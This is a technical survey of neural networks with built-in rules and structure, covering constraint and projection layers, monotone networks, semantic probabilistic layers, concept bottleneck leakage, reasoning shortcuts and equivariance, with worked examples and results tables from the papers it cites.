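On the interval from 2 to 5, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the endpoints give 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.25. An average of two corners lies on the line between them, so it is inside the region, and averaging in more corners one at a time keeps the result inside. Because a softmax weight is never exactly zero, the output can get as close to the edge as training requires but can't reach it.

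The region can change with every input. On the interval from 4 to 5, the same weights would give 4.75, so the network has to change them to 0.75 and 0.25 to keep its answer at 4.25. ConstraintNet therefore receives a description of the region as an extra input and trains on random regions that contain the right answer.

Brosowsky and colleagues tested the method on locating the nose and eyes in photographs of celebrities. They compared it with an unconstrained network and with a projection layer, which moves an unconstrained output to the nearest point in the allowed region.

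| Rule | Network | Squared error | Time for all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Free | 17.4 | 32.9 s |
| Inside a box around the face | ConstraintNet | 11.2 | 33.2 s |
| | Projection | 12.0 | 64.8 s |
| Inside the box, eyes above the nose, left eye to the left of the right eye | ConstraintNet | 9.7 | 33.7 s |
| | Projection | 10.4 | 67.5 s |

ConstraintNet is almost as fast as the free network. When the task was to find only the nose inside a triangle, ConstraintNet took 34 seconds and the projection layer took 296. The gain in accuracy over the free network is harder to interpret, because both constrained networks received the box, which was certain to contain the right answer, and the free network did not. Giving a free network the box as an extra input would show how much of the gain comes from the constraint and how much from the information in the box.

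The method needs a list of corners, and *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) points out that their number can grow exponentially with the number of outputs. A cube in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners. It is easy to split into 20 separate intervals, but this doesn't work when the rule ties the outputs together.

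### Monotone functions that are not convex

Monotone networks keep the weights in every layer non-negative, instead of adding one layer at the end to enforce the rule. In the curve-fitting test by Wiedemann and colleagues, this removed every violation of the rule but slightly reduced accuracy. The restriction doesn't have to slow the finished network, because the program can store the non-negative weights once training ends.

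As the toy drug network showed, non-negative weights with ReLU units allow only convex functions. Extra layers don't help, because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and it stays convex when its negative values are replaced with zero. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that, with several inputs, raising one can never reduce the network's sensitivity to another. This stricter limit excludes even the maximum of two numbers, although it is monotone and convex. When x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, the maximum rises with x₁, but when x₂ increases to 3, small changes in x₁ have no effect. A monotone ReLU network therefore can't even approximate the formula that C-HMCNN uses.

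The sign of the weights is not the problem by itself. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) cites a theorem from 2010 that networks with non-negative weights can approximate any non-decreasing function if the designer chooses a suitable activation. Besides the flipped activations described earlier, Sartor and colleagues offer a simpler remedy, which is to keep ReLU and make all the weights zero or negative. Each layer then reverses the order of its inputs, and an even number of reversals restores it. For example,

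output = ReLU(3 − ReLU(3 − dose))

gives 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 for doses 1 to 5. This curve climbs and then levels off, so it is not convex. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of this kind can approximate any monotone function. That doesn't make the network economical, since *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that monotone networks can need many more units than free ones to approximate the same monotone function.

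### Any rule that logic can express

Hierarchies, regions and monotonicity each need their own layer. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, present one that accepts any logical formula about yes-or-no labels. It gives a probability to each complete combination of labels y:

p(y) = q(y) × c(y) / Z

Here q(y) is the probability the network gives the combination y, c(y) is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations, which makes the results add up to 1. The layer multiplies the probability of any combination that breaks the rules by zero, regardless of what the network has learned. It predicts a combination with positive probability, so its prediction always obeys the rules.

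Suppose the rules are "if cat, then animal" and "if dog, then animal", and the network gives independent probabilities of 0.8 to cat, 0.1 to dog and 0.6 to animal.

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.432 | 0.643 |
| Animal only | 0.108 | 0.161 |
| None of the three | 0.072 | 0.107 |
| Cat, dog and animal | 0.048 | 0.071 |
| Dog and animal | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| The three forbidden combinations together | 0.328 | 0 |

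The total probability of animal rises from 0.6 to 0.89, and that of cat falls from 0.8 to 0.71. C-HMCNN can only raise the score of the wider class, whereas in this layer a low score for animal also lowers the probability of cat.

The tests were to find the shortest path through a small grid, to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, and to find the easiest route across maps from the game Warcraft II. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right and the percentage that were valid, meaning they formed a connected path or a proper ranking.

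| Method | Grid: right | Grid: valid | Sushi: right | Sushi: valid | Warcraft: right | Warcraft: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.6 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Penalty in the loss | 28.5 | 75.2 | 15.0 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6 | 100 | 20.8 | 100 | 78.2 | 100 |

Four items have 24 possible orders, so a random valid ranking would be right 4.2% of the time. The free network did worse than that because it rarely produced a valid ranking. On the Warcraft maps, the layer was slightly less accurate on individual squares (96.3% against 97.7%), because a valid route that differs from the correct one can get many squares wrong at once. The hard constraint accounts for only part of the improvement. Ahmed and colleagues also let q represent correlations between labels, whereas the other two methods treat the labels as independent.

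The new layer and C-HMCNN both always obey the rules. In tests on 12 hierarchies, the new layer got the complete set of labels right significantly more often than C-HMCNN on 11 of them. For microalgae, for instance, it did so 58.7% of the time, against 48.2% for C-HMCNN. Its accuracy on individual labels was slightly lower on all but one hierarchy. The paper gives no running times in seconds.

### Why compiled rules can grow out of hand

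Calculating Z by listing every combination would soon be hopeless, since 20 kinds of animal plus the label "animal" give about two million. Ahmed and colleagues instead compile the rules into a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that shares repeated work. For the example, the circuit amounts to

Z = P(animal) + P(not animal) × P(not cat) × P(not dog) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.672

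If the picture shows an animal, the rules allow any combination of the labels "cat" and "dog", so the probabilities of those combinations add up to 1 and can be left out of the calculation. Each further kind of animal adds one multiplication instead of doubling the computation.

This saving depends on the rules splitting into separate pieces. Calculation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, but in the worst case that size grows exponentially with the formula, as *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes. A compiler that lists the combinations a rule permits, like the one in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), produces a piece of the circuit with up to roughly 2ⁿ × n parts for a rule with n labels, or about 10,000 parts for 10 labels and 21 million for 20.

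*Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) measures the growth on a catalogue of rules about pizzas. Allowing a second topping increased the number of basic statements from 201 to 302, the size of the circuit from 3,182 to 12,064 nodes, and the compilation time from 0.9 to 60 seconds. With a third topping there were only 403 statements, but compilation failed after using more than 22 GB of memory. This happened because the rules link the toppings. Whether a pizza is vegetarian depends on all its toppings, so the compiler can't deal with them one at a time.

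More permissive compilers can handle larger problems, but they have drawbacks. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), an exact compiler called d4 can handle the rules of 6 × 6 Sudoku but not the usual 9 × 9, and its circuits work only if the network treats the labels as independent. This rules out the correlations that helped Ahmed and colleagues. Approximate methods scale better, but they can weaken the guarantee that hard constraints are used to provide.

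Someone also has to check that the circuit expresses the intended rule. In the appendix by Ahmed and colleagues, for instance, the last step of the worked example, as worded, combines "neither cat nor dog" only with "not an animal". This would forbid a picture of a horse, which the original rules allow. *XLOG* (2026) describes software that proves a finished circuit equivalent to its formula before using it. The proof doesn't cover the earlier step of translating the program's rules into that formula.

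### Projection onto regions that change with the input

Many rules about numbers are easier to write as inequalities than as corners. Suppose two generators share a cable that can carry 10 units of power on a cool day, and the network proposes 7 and 5. This is 2 units too many, and the nearest permitted pair is 6 and 4. If the second generator must also supply at least 4.5, this correction breaks the second rule, and the nearest pair that satisfies both is 5.5 and 4.5. A projection layer's output has to satisfy all the rules at once, and the rules may change with the input, for example on a hot day when the cable can carry less.

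Recent designs differ mainly in the rules they can enforce. *Pinet* (2025) projects onto convex regions that can change with the input, describing each region as the overlap of two simpler sets. *CAffNet* (2026) enforces any number of linear inequalities, A(x)y ≤ b(x), where the coefficients A and the limits b can depend on the input x. It uses a direct formula, which avoids the search that made the projection layer slow in the nose test. *SOC-Net* (2026) extends this to second-order cones, which include limits on the length of a vector, such as the total force a robot arm may apply in any direction. It maps the network's output to a space where the rule has a standard shape, corrects it there and maps the correction back. The guarantee assumes that at least one output satisfies all the rules, so it doesn't hold for inputs where an expert's rules contradict each other.

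A convex region has exactly one nearest point to any proposal, but other regions may have several. If a robot must stay at least a metre from a post and the network proposes the post's own position, every point on the surrounding circle is equally near. *HardNet++* (2026) addresses nonlinear equations and inequalities for which no direct projection formula exists. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) lists a method for star-shaped regions, in which a straight line from one central point to any other point stays inside the region, but warns that training with this method can stall. Brosowsky and colleagues suggest cutting an irregular region into triangles, predicting a point in each and using the network to select a triangle.

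Projection can also leave backpropagation without a gradient during training. On the interval from 2 to 5, proposals of 6 and 60 both become 5, so a small change to either doesn't change the output. Projection also moves every proposal from outside the region onto its boundary. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds another layer after the projection to make the interior easier to reach. ConstraintNet avoids the problem because its averages already cover the interior.

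### Correcting the output or training through the layer

A designer can also train a network without one of these layers and add the layer afterwards. The output then obeys the rule just as strictly, but the network's training didn't account for the correction.

Brosowsky and colleagues compared ConstraintNet with an unconstrained controller on a simulated car that follows another. A formula uses distances and speeds to calculate the range of safe accelerations at each moment. The unconstrained controller crashed in 0.7% of test drives, while ConstraintNet never crashed. Clipping the unconstrained controller's output to the safe range also prevented all crashes, but it raised the error in keeping the right distance from 2.1 to 4.8 and a measure of discomfort from 0.63 to 1.52. ConstraintNet's distance error was 1.1 and its discomfort was 0.61. Unlike the unconstrained controller, ConstraintNet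 received the safe range as an input, which may explain part of its better results.

Training through a constraint layer can push scores the wrong way if the loss isn't changed. Suppose a picture shows a horse, and the network gives cat 0.3 and animal 0.1. C-HMCNN's layer raises animal to 0.3 to match cat. The ordinary loss falls as animal's value rises, but that value now comes from cat, so training wrongly raises the network's score for cat and leaves its score for animal unchanged. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore change the loss so that a subclass's score counts toward a wider class only when the subclass is a true label. Training then lowers the score for cat and raises the score for animal. They compared three versions on eight gene datasets.

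| Version | Average score | Average passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected after training | 0.225 | 58 |
| Trained through the layer, ordinary loss | 0.237 | 76 |
| Trained through the layer, changed loss | 0.241 | 75 |

The first comparison mixes two changes, because the correction after training lowers the subclass's score to match the wider class's, while the layer raises the wider class's score. The second comparison changes only the loss, and the gain is small but appears on all eight datasets.

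Training through the layer also changes what the scores beneath it mean. The network no longer needs to recognise cats as animals, because the layer does that. In a toy problem where the subclass lay apart from the rest of the wider class, the network relied on the subclass's score alone for every point in the subclass. In the cat example, the raw score for "animal" would then mean something like "an animal that no other label covers".

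### True relations between false labels

The proofs cover how the outputs relate to each other, not whether any of them is true. If the network gives a furry cushion a cat score of 0.8, C-HMCNN raises the animal score to 0.8 as well, so both scores are wrong. The outputs can even obey every rule and give the right final answer when the concepts behind them are wrong.

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extends the maximum layer to rules with several conditions, including negated ones. An example from the paper, restated here with pets, shows that the output can obey a rule and still be wrong. Every animal in a collection is a cat or a dog, so "animal and not cat" implies "dog". A picture of a cat gets scores of 0.2 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.6 for animal. The layer raises the conclusion's score to at least the lowest score among the conditions,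 here the smaller of 0.6 and 1 − 0.2, so dog rises to 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5, the unconstrained network would have reported only an animal, while the constrained one also wrongly reports a dog.

A network with such a layer can't learn to override a wrong rule, though a KBANN network sometimes can. Under the rule "if bird, then it flies", C-HMCNN must mislabel every penguin, either as a flier or as something other than a bird. Training on penguins would teach it to give them lower scores for "bird". A semantic probabilistic layer gives a penguin's true labels a probability of zero, which makes the usual training loss infinite. This exposes the bad rule if the training data include a penguin. If the first penguin appears after training, the layer returns a wrong answer that obeys the rule, with no sign of an error.

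The same applies to numerical limits. Brosowsky and colleagues note that their car could still crash if another vehicle cut in closely, because limiting its acceleration to a calculated range prevents a crash only if the calculation's assumptions hold. They also warn that a badly chosen constraint could build discrimination into a system that assesses people.

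## Whether a labelled layer means what its label says

A rule like C-HMCNN's controls how named scores relate to one another, but training still determines what each score responds to. The most direct way to make each score measure the concept it is named after is to train the named layer on examples that people have labelled with the concepts as well as the answers.

### Concepts between the input and the answer

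Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a simple recipe for this. They take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept label. The first part of the network, g, then turns the input into concepts, and the second part, f, turns the concepts into a prediction:

prediction = f(g(x))

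They tried it on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten concepts from radiology such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The other was to identify 200 bird species in about 11,800 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no features such as black wings.

The two parts can learn in different ways. In independent training, g learns from the concept labels and f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's output. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. The X-ray errors in the table are for grades that run from 0 to 3.

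| Network | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts on the side | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version, trained on a quarter of the data, did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. On birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

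A person can correct the network while using it. If a radiologist sees that a reported bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and the rest of the network recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and the simulated corrections were always right.

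Corrections also helped with the birds, but that result is harder to interpret. If most crows in the data had black wings, the researchers labelled every crow as having black wings. A "corrected" feature therefore described the species and not just the bird in the picture, which gave the model a hint about the answer.

Newer tests can have the same weakness. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system whose bottleneck is a written caption, which is the input to a text classifier. Adding one correct concept, taken from the list for the right class, to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on images from the 20 classes the system most often got wrong. The gain shows that the classifier uses the caption's content, but it is weak evidence that the captions describe the images.

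### An answer hidden in the decimals

An accurate concept can still leak information beyond what its label describes. Suppose every patient in a group has a bone spur, and g outputs 0.60 for that concept in mild cases and 0.62 in severe ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, the concept is correct for every patient. But f can multiply the value by 500, subtract 305 and apply the logistic function, which gives 0.007 for the mild cases and 0.993 for the severe ones. This leakage lets f predict severity almost perfectly, even though the concept, read as a yes or no, is the same for every patient.

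Joint training encourages a network to encode the answer in small changes to a concept's predicted probability. Predicting 0.60 instead of 0.62 adds only 0.03 to the concept's cross-entropy loss. With λ = 0.01, the weight that Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss for birds, it adds 0.0003 to the total loss. The same change lets the next layer identify the answer, which cuts the answer's loss from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to below 0.01.

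*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a formula for the amount:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the concept's yes-or-no value, ĉ is the decimal that g outputs, and H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer y once the values after the bar are known. If mild and severe cases are equally common in the example, the first term is one bit and the second is practically zero, so nearly one bit leaks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this leakage about the answer from leakage between concepts, where one concept's value carries information about another.

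Leakage doesn't require joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) discusses a network whose only concepts are "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and which must tell odd digits from even ones in data without 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts is always "no", which gives no information about the answer, but the network's decimal scores for them still help to predict it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that these scores compress the picture into a few numbers that keep some of its structure. For instance, a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the part of the network that predicts the answer can use the difference.

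A simple check is to compare f's accuracy on the decimals with its accuracy on the same concepts rounded to yes or no. A large gap means that the decimals carry extra information, and perhaps that the designers chose the wrong concepts for the task.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a finer measure. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, then trains simple classifiers, starting with the weakest concept and adding one at a time. At each step it compares how well the learned values and the true labels predict the answer. If the five least relevant concepts predict the answer 55% of the time from their true labels and 80% from their learned values, extra information about the answer has leaked into the learned values. The score averages these gaps and is zero if the learned values never do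 better than the true labels.

Two other findings are consistent with leakage but are less specific evidence of it. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate, as expected if f had been using something other than the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reports that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, but this evidence comes from post-hoc tools, which can themselves be misleading.

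### What it costs to stop the leak

If every concept is rounded to 0 or 1 before it reaches f, the decimals can no longer carry extra information. In the bone-spur example, both groups round to 1, so f can't distinguish them. But several rounded concepts together can still encode the answer. Eight yes-or-no values are enough to number 200 species, so a jointly trained network with 112 concepts could in principle be less accurate on eight of them and use those eight to encode the species. *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take.

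*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) addresses this by replacing the trained f with a fixed table of the concepts that belong to each class. The table determines the class scores, so the scores of two classes can differ only through concepts that one class has and the other lacks. This controls which concepts count towards an answer, but it doesn't show that the unit labelled "striped" responds to stripes.

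Independent training is another remedy. Because f is trained on true labels rather than g's decimals, it can't learn to decode them. Sequential training lacks this protection. Independent training's error was higher than joint training's, by 4.1 points on birds and 0.017 on X-rays, but it gave the lowest X-ray error once all ten concepts had been corrected. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can change the concepts to improve the answers, so some of its accuracy advantage may have come from leakage.

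A milder restriction also raised the error rate, from 19.9% to 22.4%, though it made corrections work better. The researchers limited the jointly trained bird concepts to values between 0 and 1, instead of letting f read the unbounded scores behind them.

Designers can instead accept that their list of concepts is incomplete and give f a declared side channel, a second path from the input, as ReNN does. The network is then less likely to learn to encode extra information in the concepts, but users have less control over its output. If a radiologist deletes a false bone spur, the side channel may still carry it, so editing a concept may not remove its influence on the prediction. Forcing such a network to use only its bottleneck after training can substantially reduce its accuracy, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

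### Right answers from wrong concepts

Concept labels are expensive, so many systems with built-in rules are trained only on the final answers, and their designers expect the rules to give the concepts their meaning. This can fail even in a small example. Each input is a pair of pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. The network labels each picture as 0 or 1, and a fixed rule computes the answer from the two labels. If the network labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, every answer is still correct, although every label is wrong.

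| True values | Reported values | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network gets every answer right even though it gets every concept wrong. The rule is correct and the data include every possible case, so collecting more data wouldn't help.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. They also show how to count shortcuts. Let g now stand for a combination of true concept values, β for the rule, and α for a table that gives the reported combination for each true one. The table fits the data perfectly if

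β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

If the data contain every combination and the network can learn any table, it can report each combination as any combination with the same answer. For an answer with n combinations, there are nⁿ ways to do this, and the total is the product of these numbers over all the answers. With two bits and two combinations per answer, the total is 2² × 2² = 16, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. With three bits and four combinations per answer, it is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

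A standard test in this field is to add two handwritten digits after training only on the sums. A network that labels the two digits together can mislabel them and still add correctly, for example by reading 3 and 6 as 4 and 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and each can be labelled as any of the ten, which gives 10¹⁰ possible labellings for that sum alone. Across all the sums, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ labellings give the right answers.

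Shortcuts leave the answers accurate and the rules satisfied, but they matter when someone relies on the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. If it registers pedestrians as red lights, it still stops whenever it should, but it attributes a stop for a pedestrian to a red light that isn't there. If engineers reuse the same concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are people in the road. Formal verification has the same weakness, because a proof that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" unit is on doesn't guarantee that it stops for people if the unit doesn't respond to them.

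### Ruling out shortcuts

One remedy is to have the same network read each picture separately, so that its reading of one digit can't depend on the other. In the addition task, this leaves only the correct solution, because two pictures of the same digit must add up to twice that digit, which fixes its value. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each. Without separate processing, between 83% and 100% of the models learned a shortcut on addition, and all of them learned one on three-bit exclusive-or. With separate processing, none of the models learned a shortcut on either task.

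The three-bit result depends on the number of bits being odd, because flipping all three changes the answer. With two bits, separate processing cuts the 16 solutions to two, the correct one and the one that flips every bit. A single labelled picture would then be enough to tell them apart.

Training on a second task can also help a network learn the intended concepts. Suppose the training data contain only the sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. A network that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 gets them all right. If it must also multiply the digits, this reading gives 1 × 1 = 1 for 0 × 2, which should be 0. In the experiment, the concepts' F1 score was practically zero after training on sums, between 38% and 78% after training on products, and at least 98% after training on both.

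Incomplete data bring shortcuts back even when the network processes the digits separately. In another version of the addition task, the network was trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made up of two even digits or two odd digits. Reading 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 gives the right sum for every even pair in the data. The paper counts 49 ways of reading the digits that fit all the sums, but solving its equations gives 36, from six for the even digits and six for the odd digits. Labels for just the digits 4 and 9 should rule out all but the correct reading.

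In practice, labels for those two digits were not enough. The researchers also tried two penalties, one that encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often and another that requires it to redraw the picture from its concepts. The table shows the concepts' F1 score for DeepProbLog, which calculates answers with a layer of probabilistic logic, and for Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which use the rules as a penalty.

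| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Labels and equal use | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| Labels, equal use and redrawing | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

Semantic Loss had an F1 score above 99% for the sums in all four rows, so its answers alone would not have revealed the problem. Redrawing is limited too, because its penalty can't detect the flip in the exclusive-or example, where a flipped bit still identifies its picture. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses such limits for both redrawing and concept labels.

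The result on real driving scenes was similar but less extreme. The system had to choose among four actions, using 21 concepts such as "road clear" and "obstacle".

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, actions only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| DeepProbLog, actions and concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Concepts first, then fixed rules | 64.8% | 60.3% |
| Bottleneck with additional unnamed concepts | 70.8% | 62.1% |

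Concept labels raised concept quality by 21 points but lowered action quality by three. The last system recovers most of the lost action quality through its unnamed concepts, which explicitly let information bypass the named ones. However, it replaces the rules with a learned layer, so it can't guarantee that its actions obey the rules. Even with full labels, the concepts scored only about 60%, partly because the labels for left turns were poor.

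Most of these remedies require people to label concepts or design extra tasks. In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues still describe finding effective remedies that need little labelling as an open problem.

### A module called "find"

In neural module networks, the labels name operations instead of concepts. The network translates a sentence into a small program and runs it with learned modules. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, counts them, filters for the black ones, counts those, and compares the two counts. Training usually checks only the final answer.

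In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the modules do what their names suggest. Each module gives every candidate box in a picture a probability of being part of its result. The researchers compared these probabilities with the correct boxes, which annotators drew for 536 examples.

| Version | Accuracy of answers | F1 for "find" |
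|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.12 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.31 |
| Small counting module that ignores overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.31 |
| The same, with isolated words and pretrained modules | 68.7% | 0.52 |

The best possible score for "find" was 0.89, because the candidate boxes didn't always fit the objects. The most accurate version judged 71% of the sentences correctly, even though its "find" module hardly found anything. Its counting module had access to the picture's features, so it could find the objects itself.

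"Find" can also do the filtering that "filter" is meant to do. Language networks mix information between words, so the representation of "dogs" may already include "black". The last version in the table prevents this by hiding the other words from the module. It also trains "find" and "filter" beforehand on labelled boxes from another dataset. Even then, the label fits some objects better than others, with an average score of 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

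A shortcut around the modules has a similar effect to a side channel. In a version that answers questions about written passages, one module could extract the answer directly. Removing that module lowered the F1 score for answers from 63.5 to 60.8, but also reduced the error in the output of "find" from 13.3 to 8.1. By contrast, training some modules directly reduced the error of "find" from 13.7 to 7.6 and slightly improved the answers.

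### Testing what a layer means

The usual test is to compare a layer's values with concept labels that were not used in training. The bird networks got about 3% of the 112 features in each photograph wrong. This test catches reasoning shortcuts if someone checks each concept and not just the average. It misses leakage, because 0.60 and 0.62 both count as a correct "yes". It also misses a concept value that responds to something else in the picture, if that thing and the concept always occur together in the test data.

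Changing one concept and watching the answer tests a different part of the network, and the result depends on how the test is done. In the two-bit example, switching either reported value changes the answer, as the rule requires, so the flipped network passes. Replacing just one reported value with the true one reveals the fault. If the true values are 0 and 1, the network reports 1 and 0, and correcting only the first gives 0 and 0, which makes the answer wrong. Correcting both gives the right answer, so the fault no longer shows.

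*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares networks under a limit on how many concepts a person may correct for each input. It also describes having a user edit the input itself, for example by removing the streaks from a picture of a skin lesion. This tests whether the concept responds to the picture, which correcting the concept's value directly can't do. But an edit may also alter something else that the network uses.

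Testing a network on new combinations of objects and backgrounds can reveal concepts that only work in familiar settings. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck networks misidentified 48% to 50%. The bottleneck networks probably made fewer errors because several species share each feature, so each feature appeared against many backgrounds during training.

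A network can do well on new combinations even if its parts don't match their names. When Subramanian and colleagues tested their picture networks on longer programs and new combinations of modules, the version with the least faithful modules tended to do best. On written passages the result was the opposite. For networks trained on questions about maximums and tested on minimums, training the modules directly raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. The two-bit flip passes every combination of inputs and can be detected only with a new rule. If the rule becomes AND, two pictures of 0 give the answer 1, because the network reads each 0 as a 1.

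The remaining test compares a layer with a measurement made without the network or its training labels. The corrected values in the X-ray experiment came mostly from a single radiologist, so a network could score well by copying that person's habits. Measuring the width of the joint in millimetres would be a more independent check. Recordings from neurons provide such a check for networks wired like a fly's brain, but there is no equivalent measurement for pathway units.

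A unit's output can match a measurement and still mislead if both depend on a third quantity. For instance, if joints narrow with age, a unit that responds to other signs of age would agree with the measured joint width without detecting narrowing. Comparing patients of the same age would show whether the unit responds to narrowing or to age.

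## What built-in structure costs as data and models grow

A network that must obey a wrong rule keeps making the same errors however many examples it trains on. A network without the rule usually starts out worse but can go on improving. An invented calculation shows the trade, with n as the number of training examples:

constrained network's error = 0.05 + 10/n

free network's error = 100/n

The 0.05 is the error from a wrong or incomplete rule, and more data doesn't reduce it. The terms 10/n and 100/n are the errors from limited data. The constrained network's term is smaller because the rule limits which functions it can learn. The two networks have equal total error when 0.05 + 10/n = 100/n, which gives n = 1,800.

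| Examples | Constrained | Free |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 1,800 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.010 |

KBANN's lead on splice junctions became a slight deficit in this way as data grew, and ReNN's gain shrank as its networks grew. But if a rule is exactly true and leaves out nothing the network needs, the 0.05 disappears and the constrained network stays ahead at every n, though its lead may become too small to be worth the effort of building in the rule.

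### Symmetry, a rule that is exactly true

Symmetry is the best-measured case. The laws of physics don't depend on which way a laboratory faces, so a network that predicts forces or motion should not depend on it either. Such a network is equivariant if changing the input changes the output in the corresponding way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x), for every rotation g and every input x

Suppose a network predicts a force on an atom of 2 units east, or (2, 0) in east–north coordinates. If the whole molecule rotates a quarter turn anticlockwise, the prediction should become 2 units north, or (0, 2). An ordinary network has to learn this from examples in many orientations, but an equivariant network does it automatically because its layers can use only certain weights. A layer that maps one two-dimensional vector to another normally has four weights. For the output to rotate with the input, the weight matrix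 must have rows (a, −b) and (b, a), so only two weights are free.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested whether built-in structure still helps when data and computing power are plentiful. They simulated 400,000 scenes of three to ten solid objects falling and colliding, and trained networks to predict the objects' positions at a third moment from their positions at two others. They compared a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a transformer that had rotations, reflections and shifts in position built in. The training runs used from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications.

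At every budget, the equivariant network's error was about half the other's. For a budget of C operations, the best achievable errors were roughly

standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

By these formulas, the standard network needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The ratio between the two errors falls from 2.3 at the smallest amount of computation to 1.8 at the largest, and the curves would cross near 10²⁷ operations. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the predicted crossing means little and the ratio may be constant.

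The equivariant network's 13-fold saving in computation may also be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the saving.

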